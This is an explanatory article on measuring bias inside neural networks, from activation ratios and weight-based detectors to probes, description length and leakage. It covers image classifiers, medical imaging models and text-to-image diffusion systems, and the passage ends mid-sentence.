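# Internal bias metrics for deep learning models, from image classifiers to multistage generative systems

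## What internal bias metrics measure, and in which models

An internal bias metric measures how a neural network represents bias or passes it on, using the network's activations, weights, embeddings or attention. An output metric uses only what the network produces, such as a classifier's predictions or an image generator's pictures. Researchers who study language models make the same distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic bias, and *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) defines those terms similarly. Researchers built most internal metrics for image classifiers and have only recently tried to adapt them to generators.

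Researchers usually examine a network's internals because a single output score can have several causes. Waterbirds, for example, is an artificial dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. According to *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), 95% of waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while the test images balance the combinations. A classifier trained on this data tends to misclassify landbirds over water, which shows up in an output metric as a gap in accuracy between groups.

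That gap could arise in at least three ways, according to *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The classifier may use the whole background, so that any stretch of water pushes it towards "waterbird". It may use one object, such as a boat that appears in the water scenes. Or the birds themselves may differ. If landbirds over water are mostly in flight, they are smaller and harder to recognise, and a classifier that uses only the bird will still fail on them. The fixes also differ, since new backgrounds would help in the first case but would not help a classifier recognise a bird in an unfamiliar pose.

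The accuracy gap can be identical in all three. Someone who already suspects the boats can label them, or edit them out and compare predictions, but the gap alone gives no reason to suspect boats in particular. Serianni and colleagues therefore use their Attention-IoU score to measure which image regions a prediction draws on.

### Three things called bias

The bird classifier performs unevenly across groups and may also rely on something it should not. People call both problems bias. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers for *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* and found the two persistently confused, with some papers even citing one problem as their motivation and then addressing the other.

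Unequal performance means that accuracy, error rate or some similar measure differs between groups. Nobody can compute it without knowing the correct answers. Dependence on an attribute means that the predictions themselves are distributed differently between groups:

$$|P(\hat{Y} \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y} \mid A=a')| > 0$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ the attribute, such as gender or background. No correct answers enter into this formula.

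Two artificial datasets show that a classifier's accuracy can differ between groups when its rate of positive predictions does not, and vice versa. In the first, Li and colleagues made one group a small minority of the training data and gave it a different correct boundary between the classes. The classifier learned the majority's boundary and did not use group membership. Its accuracy was 100% for the majority and 65.33% for the minority, but it gave both groups positive predictions at the same rate (33.3%). In the second dataset, the classifier did use group membership. It gave positive predictions to 35.9% of one group and 64.6% of the other, but its accuracy was nearly equal for the two groups (85.98% and 85.97%).

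The formula detects dependence whatever its cause, so it is a loose test of what a network relies on. If landbirds sit mostly on land in the test images, a perfect bird classifier will predict "landbird" more often over land even if it ignores the land. This is why a balanced test set matters. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a link in the data between the target and a feature irrelevant to the task, from a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that link. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. A habitat classifier, for example, should rely on the water rather than the bird.

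Stereotyped association is another kind of bias, in which a model associates a group with a role or trait that nothing in the input called for. For example, a text-processing network may represent "doctor" as closer to "man" than to "woman", an example from the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026). A model can have this bias without making a wrong prediction, or any prediction at all.

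Each meaning of bias needs its own measurements. Accuracy gaps measure unequal performance directly, and researchers compare activation strength between groups to look for signs of it inside the network. To detect reliance on a spurious correlation, they use attention maps and probes (small classifiers trained to read an attribute from a layer), preferably together with an intervention, which changes an internal quantity to see whether the output changes. Association scores on embeddings and counts of who appears in generated pictures measure stereotyped association. A good result for one kind of bias does not guarantee a good result for the others.

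### Activations, embeddings and cosine similarity

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list is produced by one unit of the layer and is called that unit's activation for the given input. For example, a unit with two inputs and the weights 2 and −1 turns the pair 0.9 and 0.4 into 2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4. For the pair 0.1 and 0.6, the sum is −0.4, which many networks replace with zero. The unit is then active for the first pair and inactive for the second. Training adjusts the weights, which usually number in the millions or billions.

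An embedding is a list of such values that stands for a whole image, word or sentence. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the angle between them, through the cosine similarity

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a network represents "doctor" as (3, 4), "man" as (4, 3) and "woman" as (0, 5). Each vector has length 5. The similarity of "doctor" to "man" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and to "woman" it is 20/25 = 0.80. The difference, 0.16, is the simplest form of an association score, and its positive sign means that "doctor" lies nearer to "man". Doubling the "doctor" vector to (6, 8) would change nothing, because only direction counts.

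Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The 0.16 measures only the geometry of the embeddings. Finding out whether any later part of the system uses it takes a separate test.

### From a classifier to a generator

An image classifier is a single network with one task. The model that Serianni and colleagues trained on Waterbirds takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a score for each of two classes. Every training image has a label, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting it. After training, the same image always produces the same activations and the same answer.

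A text-to-image diffusion system is a chain of networks. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) divides it into three independent components. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. A denoiser starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those embeddings. An image decoder turns the result into pixels.

The denoiser works on a compressed array, the latent, because denoising full-size images takes too much computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, trained the compressor and the generator separately for this reason, and one trained compressor could then serve several generators. According to the model card that Microsoft hosts as *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*, the compressor in Stable Diffusion 2 shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and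 keeps four values per position. This reduces an image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

Text encoders have changed more than the rest of this layout. Early systems used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Later ones added T5, a text-only model, and the most recent often use full language models (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *i1*). In most leading systems, the denoiser is now a transformer, the architecture that language models use.

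Microsoft's Lens Team presented a current example, Lens, in *Lens* (2026). The prompt "a photo of a doctor" passes through Lens as follows.

1. A separate language model, by default GPT-5.5, rewrites the short request as a detailed description. The original prompt is neutral, meaning that it leaves gender open. If the rewriter adds "he", the prompt is no longer neutral when it reaches the image model.
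2. The text encoder, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS, processes the description. Lens collects activations from four of its 24 layers and joins them into the text embeddings.
3. The denoiser begins with a latent of pure noise. Over 20 steps, its 48 blocks combine the latent with the text embeddings and gradually turn it into the latent of a picture.
4. The decoder, taken from another image generator called FLUX.2, converts that latent into an image of, say, 1024 by 1024 pixels.

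In pre-training, the Lens Team kept the language model and the compressor frozen and trained only the denoiser, on about 800 million images with captions written by GPT-4.1. The parts therefore retain what they learned from different data and for different purposes.

Text-to-image models usually depict a doctor as a man. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) compared 50 images per profession. Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade depicted every doctor as a man, and Meta's Emu did so in 88% of its images. Those models are now old, but the pattern persists. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney depicted a man in 73.9% of 134 images made from prompts that named no gender.

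Like the accuracy gap on landbirds, such counts don't show where the bias arises. The man in the white coat may come from the rewriter, the text encoder or the denoiser. Smith and colleagues argue that even the compression step can discard details of underrepresented groups, such as particular skin tones. The experiments in *LightFair* (2025) suggested that in Stable Diffusion the text encoder introduces bias and the denoiser increases it. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) still describes the literature on reducing bias as divided over which of those two components is responsible.

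### The gap, and why classifier metrics do not simply transfer

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) write in *Generated Bias* that metrics for how deep learning models handle bias internally had "largely been limited to simpler models like image classifiers". Audits of generators had mostly treated the whole system as a black box. The *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) supports this, since most of the studies it covers classified people or features in the finished images.

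Mandal and colleagues were motivated partly by the finding that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 showed different levels of gender bias on the same prompts. Both models use CLIP to process prompts, so the difference suggests that something after the text encoder affects bias. However, Stable Diffusion 2 uses OpenCLIP, a separately trained version, so the text encoders could also explain the difference. Mandal and colleagues proposed two scores that compare bias at the text stage with bias at the image stage. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* cites work from 2025 that has since traced demographic bias to particular dimensions inside the denoiser, and gender bias to its cross-attention layers, which relate image positions to prompt words.

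Several features of a generator stand in the way of reusing a classifier's metrics as they are:

- There is no single correct label. A landbird is a landbird, but no gender is the right one for "a photo of a doctor", so the researcher has to choose a baseline, and the verdict can turn on it. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found that three older versions of Stable Diffusion made 80–88% of pilots male. Measured against an even split, that is a heavy skew towards men. Measured against the US workforce, where 9% of pilots are women, the same models showed slightly too many women.
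- The parts use different vector spaces. Stable Diffusion 3, as *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes it, draws text vectors of 2,048 numbers from CLIP models and of 4,096 from T5. Cosine similarity is not even defined between the two. Equal length would not be enough either, since separately trained networks have no reason to give a direction the same meaning.
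- Sampling is random. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so one image says almost nothing about a tendency. Even 50 doctors without a woman among them are compatible with a true share of women of nearly 6%. Wording matters as well: Midjourney's share of men was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role, according to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*.
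- The denoiser runs many times per image. With 20 steps, a unit has 20 successive sets of activations, and a metric has to specify a step or a way of averaging. The faster version of Lens takes only four steps, so step 10 of the standard model has no obvious counterpart in it.
- Some parts are closed. Midjourney's users get pictures and nothing else, which leaves only output methods such as the composite portraits that Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, make from large numbers of generated faces. Open weights solve only part of the problem. Many leading models come with public weights and undisclosed training data, as Zeng and colleagues note, and without the data nobody can establish whether a model has exaggerated a skew or merely copied it.

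## Comparing activation strength between groups

The simplest internal quantity to compare between groups is how strongly a network's units respond. *InsideBias* (Serna, Peña and colleagues, 2020) uses this comparison to test image classifiers for bias. A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the time, learns filters, small patterns of weights that it slides across the image. A filter responds strongly where the image matches its pattern. If the training data contained few faces from some group, the filters may fit those faces poorly and respond weakly to them, even when the network classifies them correctly. Weak activation could therefore reveal a bias even if the network makes no errors on a small set of test images.

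### How InsideBias works

Each filter $i$ in layer $l$ produces a feature map, a grid with one activation $A_i^{[l]}(x,y)$ for each position in the image. InsideBias reduces these grids to one number in four steps.

1. Average each feature map over its $n_1 \times n_2$ positions: $$\overline{A_i^{[l]}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{x,y} A_i^{[l]}(x,y)$$
2. Keep only the largest average in the layer: $$\lambda^{[l]} = \max_i \overline{A_i^{[l]}}$$
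3. Average $\lambda^{[l]}$ over the images of each group $k$, which gives $\lambda^{[l]}_k$.
4. Divide the lowest group's value by the highest group's. The result is the Activation Ratio: $$\Lambda^{[l]} = \frac{\min_k \lambda^{[l]}_k}{\max_k \lambda^{[l]}_k}$$

Suppose three groups have the values 4, 3 and 2. The ratio of the lowest value to the highest is 2/4 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that all groups activate the layer equally. The middle value doesn't affect the ratio, so 4, 4 and 2 would also give 0.5.

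A model counts as biased if its ratio falls below a threshold $\tau$. Serna and colleagues recommend computing the ratio from the final layers. Early layers respond to colour and texture. One group of faces activated these layers less than the others did, even in networks trained mostly on that group, but this did not reduce accuracy on that group.

### Experiments on digits and faces

The first experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with colour added. Serna and colleagues trained 31 digit classifiers. For 30 of them, one digit had a particular colour (say red) in 90% of its training images, and the other nine digits never had that colour. The last classifier was trained on equal numbers of images in each colour. On test digits split evenly among the three colours, the biased classifiers tended to activate more strongly for the colour they had been biased towards, while the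 unbiased one responded about equally to all three.

The second experiment used gender classifiers and DiveFace, a collection of 72,000 photographs of 24,000 people in three broad ancestry groups. Serna and colleagues trained four small VGG networks and four small ResNet networks, each on 18,000 faces. For each architecture, three networks got 90% of their faces from one group and 5% from each of the others, and the fourth got equal shares from all three. The researchers measured accuracy on 18,000 faces of people who were not in the training data, but computed the Activation Ratio in the last convolutional layer from only 15 photographs.

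| Network and main training group | Accuracy, East Asian (%) | Accuracy, African and South Asian (%) | Accuracy, European (%) | Largest gap (points) | Activation Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, East Asian | 95.72 | 94.16 | 94.68 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| VGG, African and South Asian | 92.6 | 95.82 | 94.06 | 3.2 | 0.69 |
| VGG, European | 92.46 | 94.63 | 96.71 | 4.3 | 0.82 |
| VGG, equal shares | 94.84 | 95.69 | 95.28 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
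| ResNet, East Asian | 96.84 | 94.14 | 94.45 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, African and South Asian | 93.29 | 96.86 | 95.40 | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| ResNet, European | 94.80 | 95.21 | 97.01 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, equal shares | 95.50 | 95.35 | 96.11 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

(The 92.6 is a correction. The paper prints 94.16, which does not fit the average and standard deviation in the same row.)

All eight networks classified the 15 faces correctly with at least 99.9% average confidence, so their predictions did not reveal any bias. The ratios separated the six biased networks, which scored 0.90 or less, from the two trained on equal shares, which scored 0.93 and 0.99.

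This is a neat result, but the margin is thin. Serna and colleagues give no value for $\tau$, and although any value between 0.90 and 0.93 would work, it could be chosen only after seeing the results. A threshold of 0.95, which suits the ResNets, would wrongly flag the evenly trained VGG as biased, while 0.84, which suits the VGGs, would miss all three biased ResNets. An auditor with a new architecture would need some networks already known to be unbiased to set the threshold.

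The ratio is also a poor predictor of the size of the accuracy gap. The VGGs trained mostly on East Asian and mostly on European faces have almost the same ratio, but the accuracy gap is nearly three times as large in the one trained mostly on European faces. The group with the weakest activation is also not always the one with the lowest accuracy. In the VGG trained mostly on East Asian faces, accuracy was lowest for the African and South Asian group, but its activation was 2.89, against 2.90 for the favoured group. The low ratio came from European faces, whose activation was 2.41. Some of this mismatch may be due to chance, since there were only 15 photographs.

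InsideBias did little better than chance in a larger test. *IFBiD* (Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues, 2021) used 60 photographs to test it on 6,000 gender classifiers, each trained on faces from a single group. InsideBias detected 23% of the classifiers biased towards Asian faces, 86% of those biased towards Black faces and 3% of those biased towards Caucasian faces. The average was 37%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three groups.

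### What else changes activation strength

InsideBias assumes that strong activation is a sign of well-learned features. The two experiments cast doubt on this assumption because they involve different kinds of bias. In the digit data, red nearly determines the correct answer, so strong activation for red probably reflects reliance on a spurious correlation. In the face data, every group is half men and half women, so ancestry doesn't predict gender and strong activation must reflect something else, such as familiarity. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a low ratio alone which of these problems a network has.

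A low ratio may not indicate bias. The unit that turned 0.9 and 0.4 into 1.4 in the earlier example would give 0.7 if the image were half as bright. In a simple network without additive constants, halving every pixel halves every activation in every layer and leaves the predicted class unchanged. Photographing one group in poorer light would therefore lower the ratio even if the network had learned both groups' features equally well.

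Face recognition researchers have run into a similar problem with the length of a face's embedding, which they use as a measure of image quality. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) notes that motion blur, occlusion and lighting can inflate it, giving an unidentifiable face a high score. *FunFace* (2026) found that faces with longer embeddings were more useful for recognition among low-scoring images, but less useful among high-scoring ones. Embedding length and $\lambda$ are different quantities, but with both it is easy to assume that stronger means better. Serna and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing 15 photographs with similar pose, lighting and quality. An auditor with less uniform photographs would first have to match them between groups.

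Some networks remove differences in activation strength by design. *Instance Normalization* (2016) introduced a layer that discards an image's contrast by shifting and rescaling each feature map separately. Every map then averages zero, so the first step of InsideBias returns the same value for every image. If a later operation sets negative values to zero, the averages differ again, but they depend on how the values are distributed over the map, not on how strong the original response was.

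The scale of a single unit is arbitrary too. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that in networks that replace negative sums with zero, multiplying a unit's activation by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The paper uses this fact to argue against rankings based on variance, but it applies equally to a maximum taken over feature maps. Suppose one feature map averages 4 for group X and 2 for group Y, and another averages 3 for both. The larger average for each group is then 4 for X and 3 for Y, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying the second map by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten gives 30 and 30, a ratio of 1. Rescaling the first map instead gives 40 and 20, a ratio of 0.5, although all three networks make identical predictions on every image.

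### One unit or the whole layer

Taking the maximum also ignores nearly all of the layer's activations. If 99 feature maps respond half as strongly to one group and a single dominant map responds equally to all groups, the ratio is 1. Serna and colleagues also tried the average but report that the maximum was the better estimator. Their intuition is that the strongest responses mark the most discriminating patterns.

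Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, kept all the feature maps. For each group, they averaged the activations in a layer and subtracted the average over all groups to show where the group was above or below the norm. They compared 126 combinations of race, age and gender in three older classifiers. These had been trained on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, and none had been trained to predict race, age or gender. Age produced the clearest differences, and gender mattered mostly between the ages of 10 and 59.

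Krug and Stober note that similar activation profiles are desirable if a network should ignore the attribute, as in a loan decision, but that different profiles can be useful where groups need different treatment, as in personalised medicine. A difference in activation is therefore a reason to investigate further, starting by intervening on the units involved.

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) compared activations in small language models on pairs of prompts identical except for one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", which avoids the problem of unmatched inputs. They ranked units by the absolute difference in activation and silenced the top ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top unit for religion scored 32% higher than the second, yet silencing it changed the overall score on a stereotype benchmark only from 1.70% to 1.82%. Silencing five units reduced the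 religion score for ambiguous questions from 5.33% to 3.67%, but silencing 40 raised it to 6.67%.

The reason, according to Martra and colleagues, is that the absolute difference has no sign. The selected units therefore include some that push towards the stereotype and some that push against it. The Activation Ratio has a related limitation, since it measures how far apart the groups are but not how that difference affects the prediction.

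### Detecting bias from the weights alone

The poor result for InsideBias on 6,000 classifiers came from a comparison with IFBiD (Inference-Free Bias Detection), a newer method by the same group. IFBiD uses no test images. Its detector is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and predicts how that network is biased.

Serna and colleagues built 84,000 small classifiers with known biases to train and test the IFBiD detector. For 48,000 digit classifiers, they gave each digit a typical colour and set the strength of the bias by changing how much the colours varied. The other 36,000 were gender classifiers, each trained on one ancestry group. Because training starts from random weights, the same filter may end up in different positions in different networks. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020) found that the weights contributing to bias also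 differed across ten networks with the same architecture. IFBiD therefore scans each layer's weights for patterns regardless of their position.

According to the *IFBiD* slides (Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues, 2022), the detector distinguished very strong from very weak colour bias in 99.7% of digit classifiers. It identified the correct level out of four in 71.5%, where guessing would give 25%, and the favoured ancestry group in 83.6% of gender classifiers.

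However, the face experiment included no evenly trained networks. It shows that the detector can infer from a network's weights which group the network was trained on, but not that the detector can tell a biased face classifier from an unbiased one. The detector also works only on networks with the same architecture as those it was trained on. About 100 example networks were enough for roughly 90% accuracy on the easiest task, but retraining a large image generator even 100 times would be prohibitively expensive.

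Later researchers have found ways to avoid some of that cost. BEE, a method by Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, needs only one classifier, built on embeddings from a model such as CLIP that represents images and text in the same space. Each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ in that space, which starts out as the embedding of the class name and drifts during training. BEE scores every concept $c$ that is unrelated to the classes by

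$$s_k(c) = w_k^\top c - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^\top c$$

A high score means that training has pulled the class towards that concept compared with some other class. Firemen scored high for "fire truck", and Păduraru and colleagues generated pictures to test this link. The classifier recognised every peafowl pictured alone but only 5.3% of those pictured with firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck". Unlike IFBiD, BEE identifies the suspected cause, which makes this test possible.

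In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the fact that many public models are adapted from the same base model. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only what the later training changed. Using a single layer, their best method predicted which classes had been in a model's training data with 79% to 97% accuracy across four families of image models. It also identified the training class of more than 99% of Stable Diffusion add-ons (small sets of extra weights that adapt the generator to new material) when the class was among those used to train the method. Weights can therefore now be used to identify training data for parts of a generator, at least among models with a shared origin. But knowing what a model was trained on does not establish how it behaves, and Shin and colleagues did not test for bias. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which presents another method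 of this kind, warns that accuracy on such benchmarks does not establish that the networks are fair.

### Why activation strength misleads in a denoiser

Researchers can compute the Activation Ratio inside a text-to-image system, but in a current denoiser the maximum would probably come from a unit whose activation barely depends on the prompt. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, found that the largest activations in Stable Diffusion 3 occur in one fixed dimension, number 810, at every image position. Their size stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts. If prompts about men and prompts about women both give 150, the ratio is 1 regardless of what the images show.

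That dimension is also largely unrelated to who is in the picture. When Gan and colleagues set it to zero in one layer, the images kept their subjects, colours and layout and matched their prompts about as well as before, but textures, eyes and hair deteriorated. Flux has two such dimensions, according to *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025).

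Even without these dimensions, activation strength would still depend on the time step. The large activations in Stable Diffusion 3 grow steadily as the noise disappears. Other activations change differently. *TASQ* (2026) found that in SANA-1.6B, typical activation size tends to fall over the 20 steps in early blocks but can rise sharply and peak midway in deeper ones. *Chameleon* (2026) describes a shift from noisy, extreme values at the start to tightly clustered ones at the end. A ratio averaged over all steps would mostly reflect the steps with the largest activations. A comparison between groups would therefore have to use the same step, and preferably the same starting noise.

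The groups themselves are harder to define. InsideBias sorts photographs by who is in them, but with a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", there is no person to sort by until the denoiser has drawn one. Researchers could write "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" instead, but they would then measure the response to those words and not what the system does when the prompt leaves gender open. They could also sort the finished pictures by apparent gender and trace the activations back, but then the bias under study would determine the size of the groups. If all 50 doctors a generator draws are men, there is no second group to compare.

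## Testing what a layer reveals about gender, race or background

InsideBias uses only the strongest response in a layer, whereas a probe uses all the activations together. To find out whether a bird classifier registers the background, for example, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run images through it and record one layer's activations for each, together with a label for the background (land or water).
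3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on images that played no part in training it.

If the probe accurately predicts the background of new images, the layer contains information about the background, and researchers say that the layer encodes it. The procedure works on any network with accessible activations, including the denoiser of an image generator.

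### Comparing a probe with controls

A probe's accuracy can be compared with chance, which is 50% for two equally common groups. But when one group is much larger, a probe can reach high accuracy by always predicting that group. Medical researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

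A probe can easily beat chance. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) probed networks that detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using 127,118 scans of 42,884 patients from the public CheXpert dataset. They froze each network, replaced its final layer and trained the new layer to predict the patient's self-reported race. Earlier researchers had obtained good accuracy with this test and concluded that disease detectors were likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

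Glocker and colleagues added three networks for comparison. The first was trained to detect disease using data from White patients only. The second was an ImageNet classifier that had not been trained on X-rays. The third was untrained, with random weights.

| Frozen network | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
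| ImageNet classifier | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The full disease detector scored at most 0.01 above the ImageNet classifier. Even the random network scored well above 0.5, because a random transformation of an image preserves much of the information in it. These controls suggest that the 0.78 reflects a property of the X-rays that almost any network preserves, rather than something the network learned about race while learning to detect disease.

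*An investigation into the causes of race bias* reached a similar result in 2025 with networks that outline the heart in MRI scans. The researchers trained five versions on patient groups ranging from all Black to all White. A classifier could read race from the internal representations of every version, with scores between 0.949 and 0.951, so an imbalance in the training data can't explain why race was readable. Maps of which parts of the scans were useful for classifying race mostly highlighted regions outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin.

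### Probe size and the amount of data

A large probe can memorise its training examples, which makes its training accuracy meaningless. Krug and Stober faced this problem when probing the same three ImageNet classifiers whose activation profiles they had compared. Their probes assigned each face to one of the 126 groups from that comparison, so chance accuracy was 0.8%. They had at most 128 images per group and trained on 90% of them. For one early layer of ResNet50, a linear probe would have needed 101,154,816 weights, or about 7,000 for every training image.

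To reduce that number, Krug and Stober shrank every feature map to at most 8 by 8 values. Even so, probes on the middle layers of ResNet50 and InceptionV3 classified the training faces very accurately but did poorly on new ones. They concluded that the layers encode the groups, but not in a form general enough for a linear probe. The same result would appear if the probes had memorised the training faces. Krug and Stober checked that accuracy on new faces never fell during training, which rules out training for too long, but the probes could still have been too large for their data.

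The groups were hardest to separate at the input and output and easiest in between. Probes did best on layer 4 of those examined in VGG16 and on layer 9 in InceptionV3, while in ResNet50 they did about equally well on layers 6 to 17. The weak result at the input may come partly from the shrinking, since a colour photograph reduced to 8 by 8 positions gives the probe only 192 numbers, while a middle layer with 512 feature maps gives it tens of thousands. In layer 15 of ResNet50, which Krug and Stober chose as representative, none of the probes' most frequent mistakes involved gender. Those that involved age usually put a face in a neighbouring age group, which suggests that the layer represents age as a continuum.

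The result also depends on the type of probe. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared three types on models that match X-rays with medical text. A nearest-neighbour probe, which assigns each scan to the group of the scans most similar to it, predicted race at close to chance on almost every model. A linear probe also failed on some models, but a small network with several layers could still detect race. An auditor who tried only the nearest-neighbour probe would have concluded that most of these models don't encode race.

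How powerful a probe should be depends on what follows the layer. A classifier's final layer usually computes a weighted sum, so a linear probe is a fair test of what it could extract from the layer just before it. An earlier layer is followed by many others, which together could extract information that a linear probe misses.

### Description length

Held-out accuracy also doesn't show how easily a probe can extract the information. Probes on two layers may both reach 95% accuracy, although one needed a hundred examples and the other needed thousands. *EigenNoise* (2022) notes that probes on random representations sometimes do about as well as probes on trained ones, so it measures description length instead of accuracy. Voita and Titov proposed this measure for language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

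Imagine sending someone the gender labels of 1,000 faces, half of them men, when the recipient already has the activations. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With a probe, sender and recipient can both predict the next label, and a good prediction makes the label cheaper to send. The probe then trains on that label and predicts the next one. The total cost is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta_{t-1})$$

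where $x_t$ stands for the activations for face $t$, $y_t$ for its label, and $\theta_{t-1}$ for the probe's weights after the previous labels.

Suppose a probe on layer A guesses at random on the first 100 faces and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take one bit each to encode and the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If a probe on layer B needs 600 faces to become equally good, the total is about 661 bits. Both probes reach the same accuracy, but layer A encodes gender in a form that is much easier to extract. Memorising labels doesn't reduce the total, because the probe has to predict each label before it trains on it.

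*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a second way to compute the length, which adds the probe's errors to a penalty for its complexity. The penalty grows as the probe's weights move away from the values assumed before seeing any data. A probe with a hundred million finely adjusted weights would therefore score badly even if it made no errors.

According to Voita and Titov, description length is more informative and more stable than accuracy. It still needs a control, because Glocker and colleagues' random network would also have shortened the code for race. The useful comparison is between the trained network's code length and the random network's.

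### Leakage

A probe can also compare a model with its training data. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) asked whether classifiers reveal more about gender than their training labels do. They tested two classifiers that didn't have to predict gender. One identified objects in COCO, a photograph collection with labels for 80 kinds of object, and the other identified actions in imSitu, a collection of pictures of people doing things.

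The labels of the objects in a picture can be a clue to the gender of the person in it. In COCO, for example, pictures of plates include disproportionately many women. Wang and colleagues trained a small network, the attacker, to guess gender from the true labels and called its accuracy dataset leakage. They trained another attacker on the classifier's scores for each label and called its accuracy model leakage. The data for both attackers had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

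The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a classifier makes mistakes and mistakes hide information. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the classifier. If $a$ is that accuracy, bias amplification is

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

where $\lambda_M(a)$ is the model leakage and $\lambda_D(a)$ is the leakage of the degraded labels. The baseline is thus an imaginary classifier that makes equally many mistakes but makes them at random.

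Wang and colleagues then removed images until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women, and trained new classifiers on the rest.

| Training data | Leakage of true labels (%) | Leakage of degraded labels (%) | Model leakage (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
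| imSitu, original | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Balancing removed almost all information about gender from the labels, as intended. Model leakage fell by seven points in COCO but by only two in imSitu, and amplification did not fall in either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers use features that nobody labelled. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a classifier may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children appear more often with women, so its scores for cooking will still reveal gender, even in a dataset with equal numbers of male and female cooks.

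Balancing also cut the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156, and the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, fell from 53.75 to 42.89.

The size of the amplification may be overstated. The attacker on the true labels received only the presence or absence of each label, while the attacker on the classifier received a graded score for each one. Graded scores contain more detail, so they would probably leak more even if the classifier had no bias. This problem affects the balanced and original data alike, so it doesn't undermine the finding that balancing failed to reduce amplification.

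The attacker's design had less influence on measured leakage. On COCO, model leakage was 70.5% to 71.0% with attackers of two or four layers, 68.8% with a single-layer attacker, and 68.5% with the four-layer attacker given a quarter of the data. A better attacker might still reveal more leakage, so Wang and colleagues treat the measured value as a lower bound.

### Encoded but not used

Probes on medical models almost always find protected attributes. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reported in 2024 that networks for X-ray, eye and skin images encode age, race and sex. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear probe on a general-purpose X-ray model with three experienced radiologists, using 480 scans balanced by sex, age and race. The probe predicted these attributes better than the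 radiologists did.

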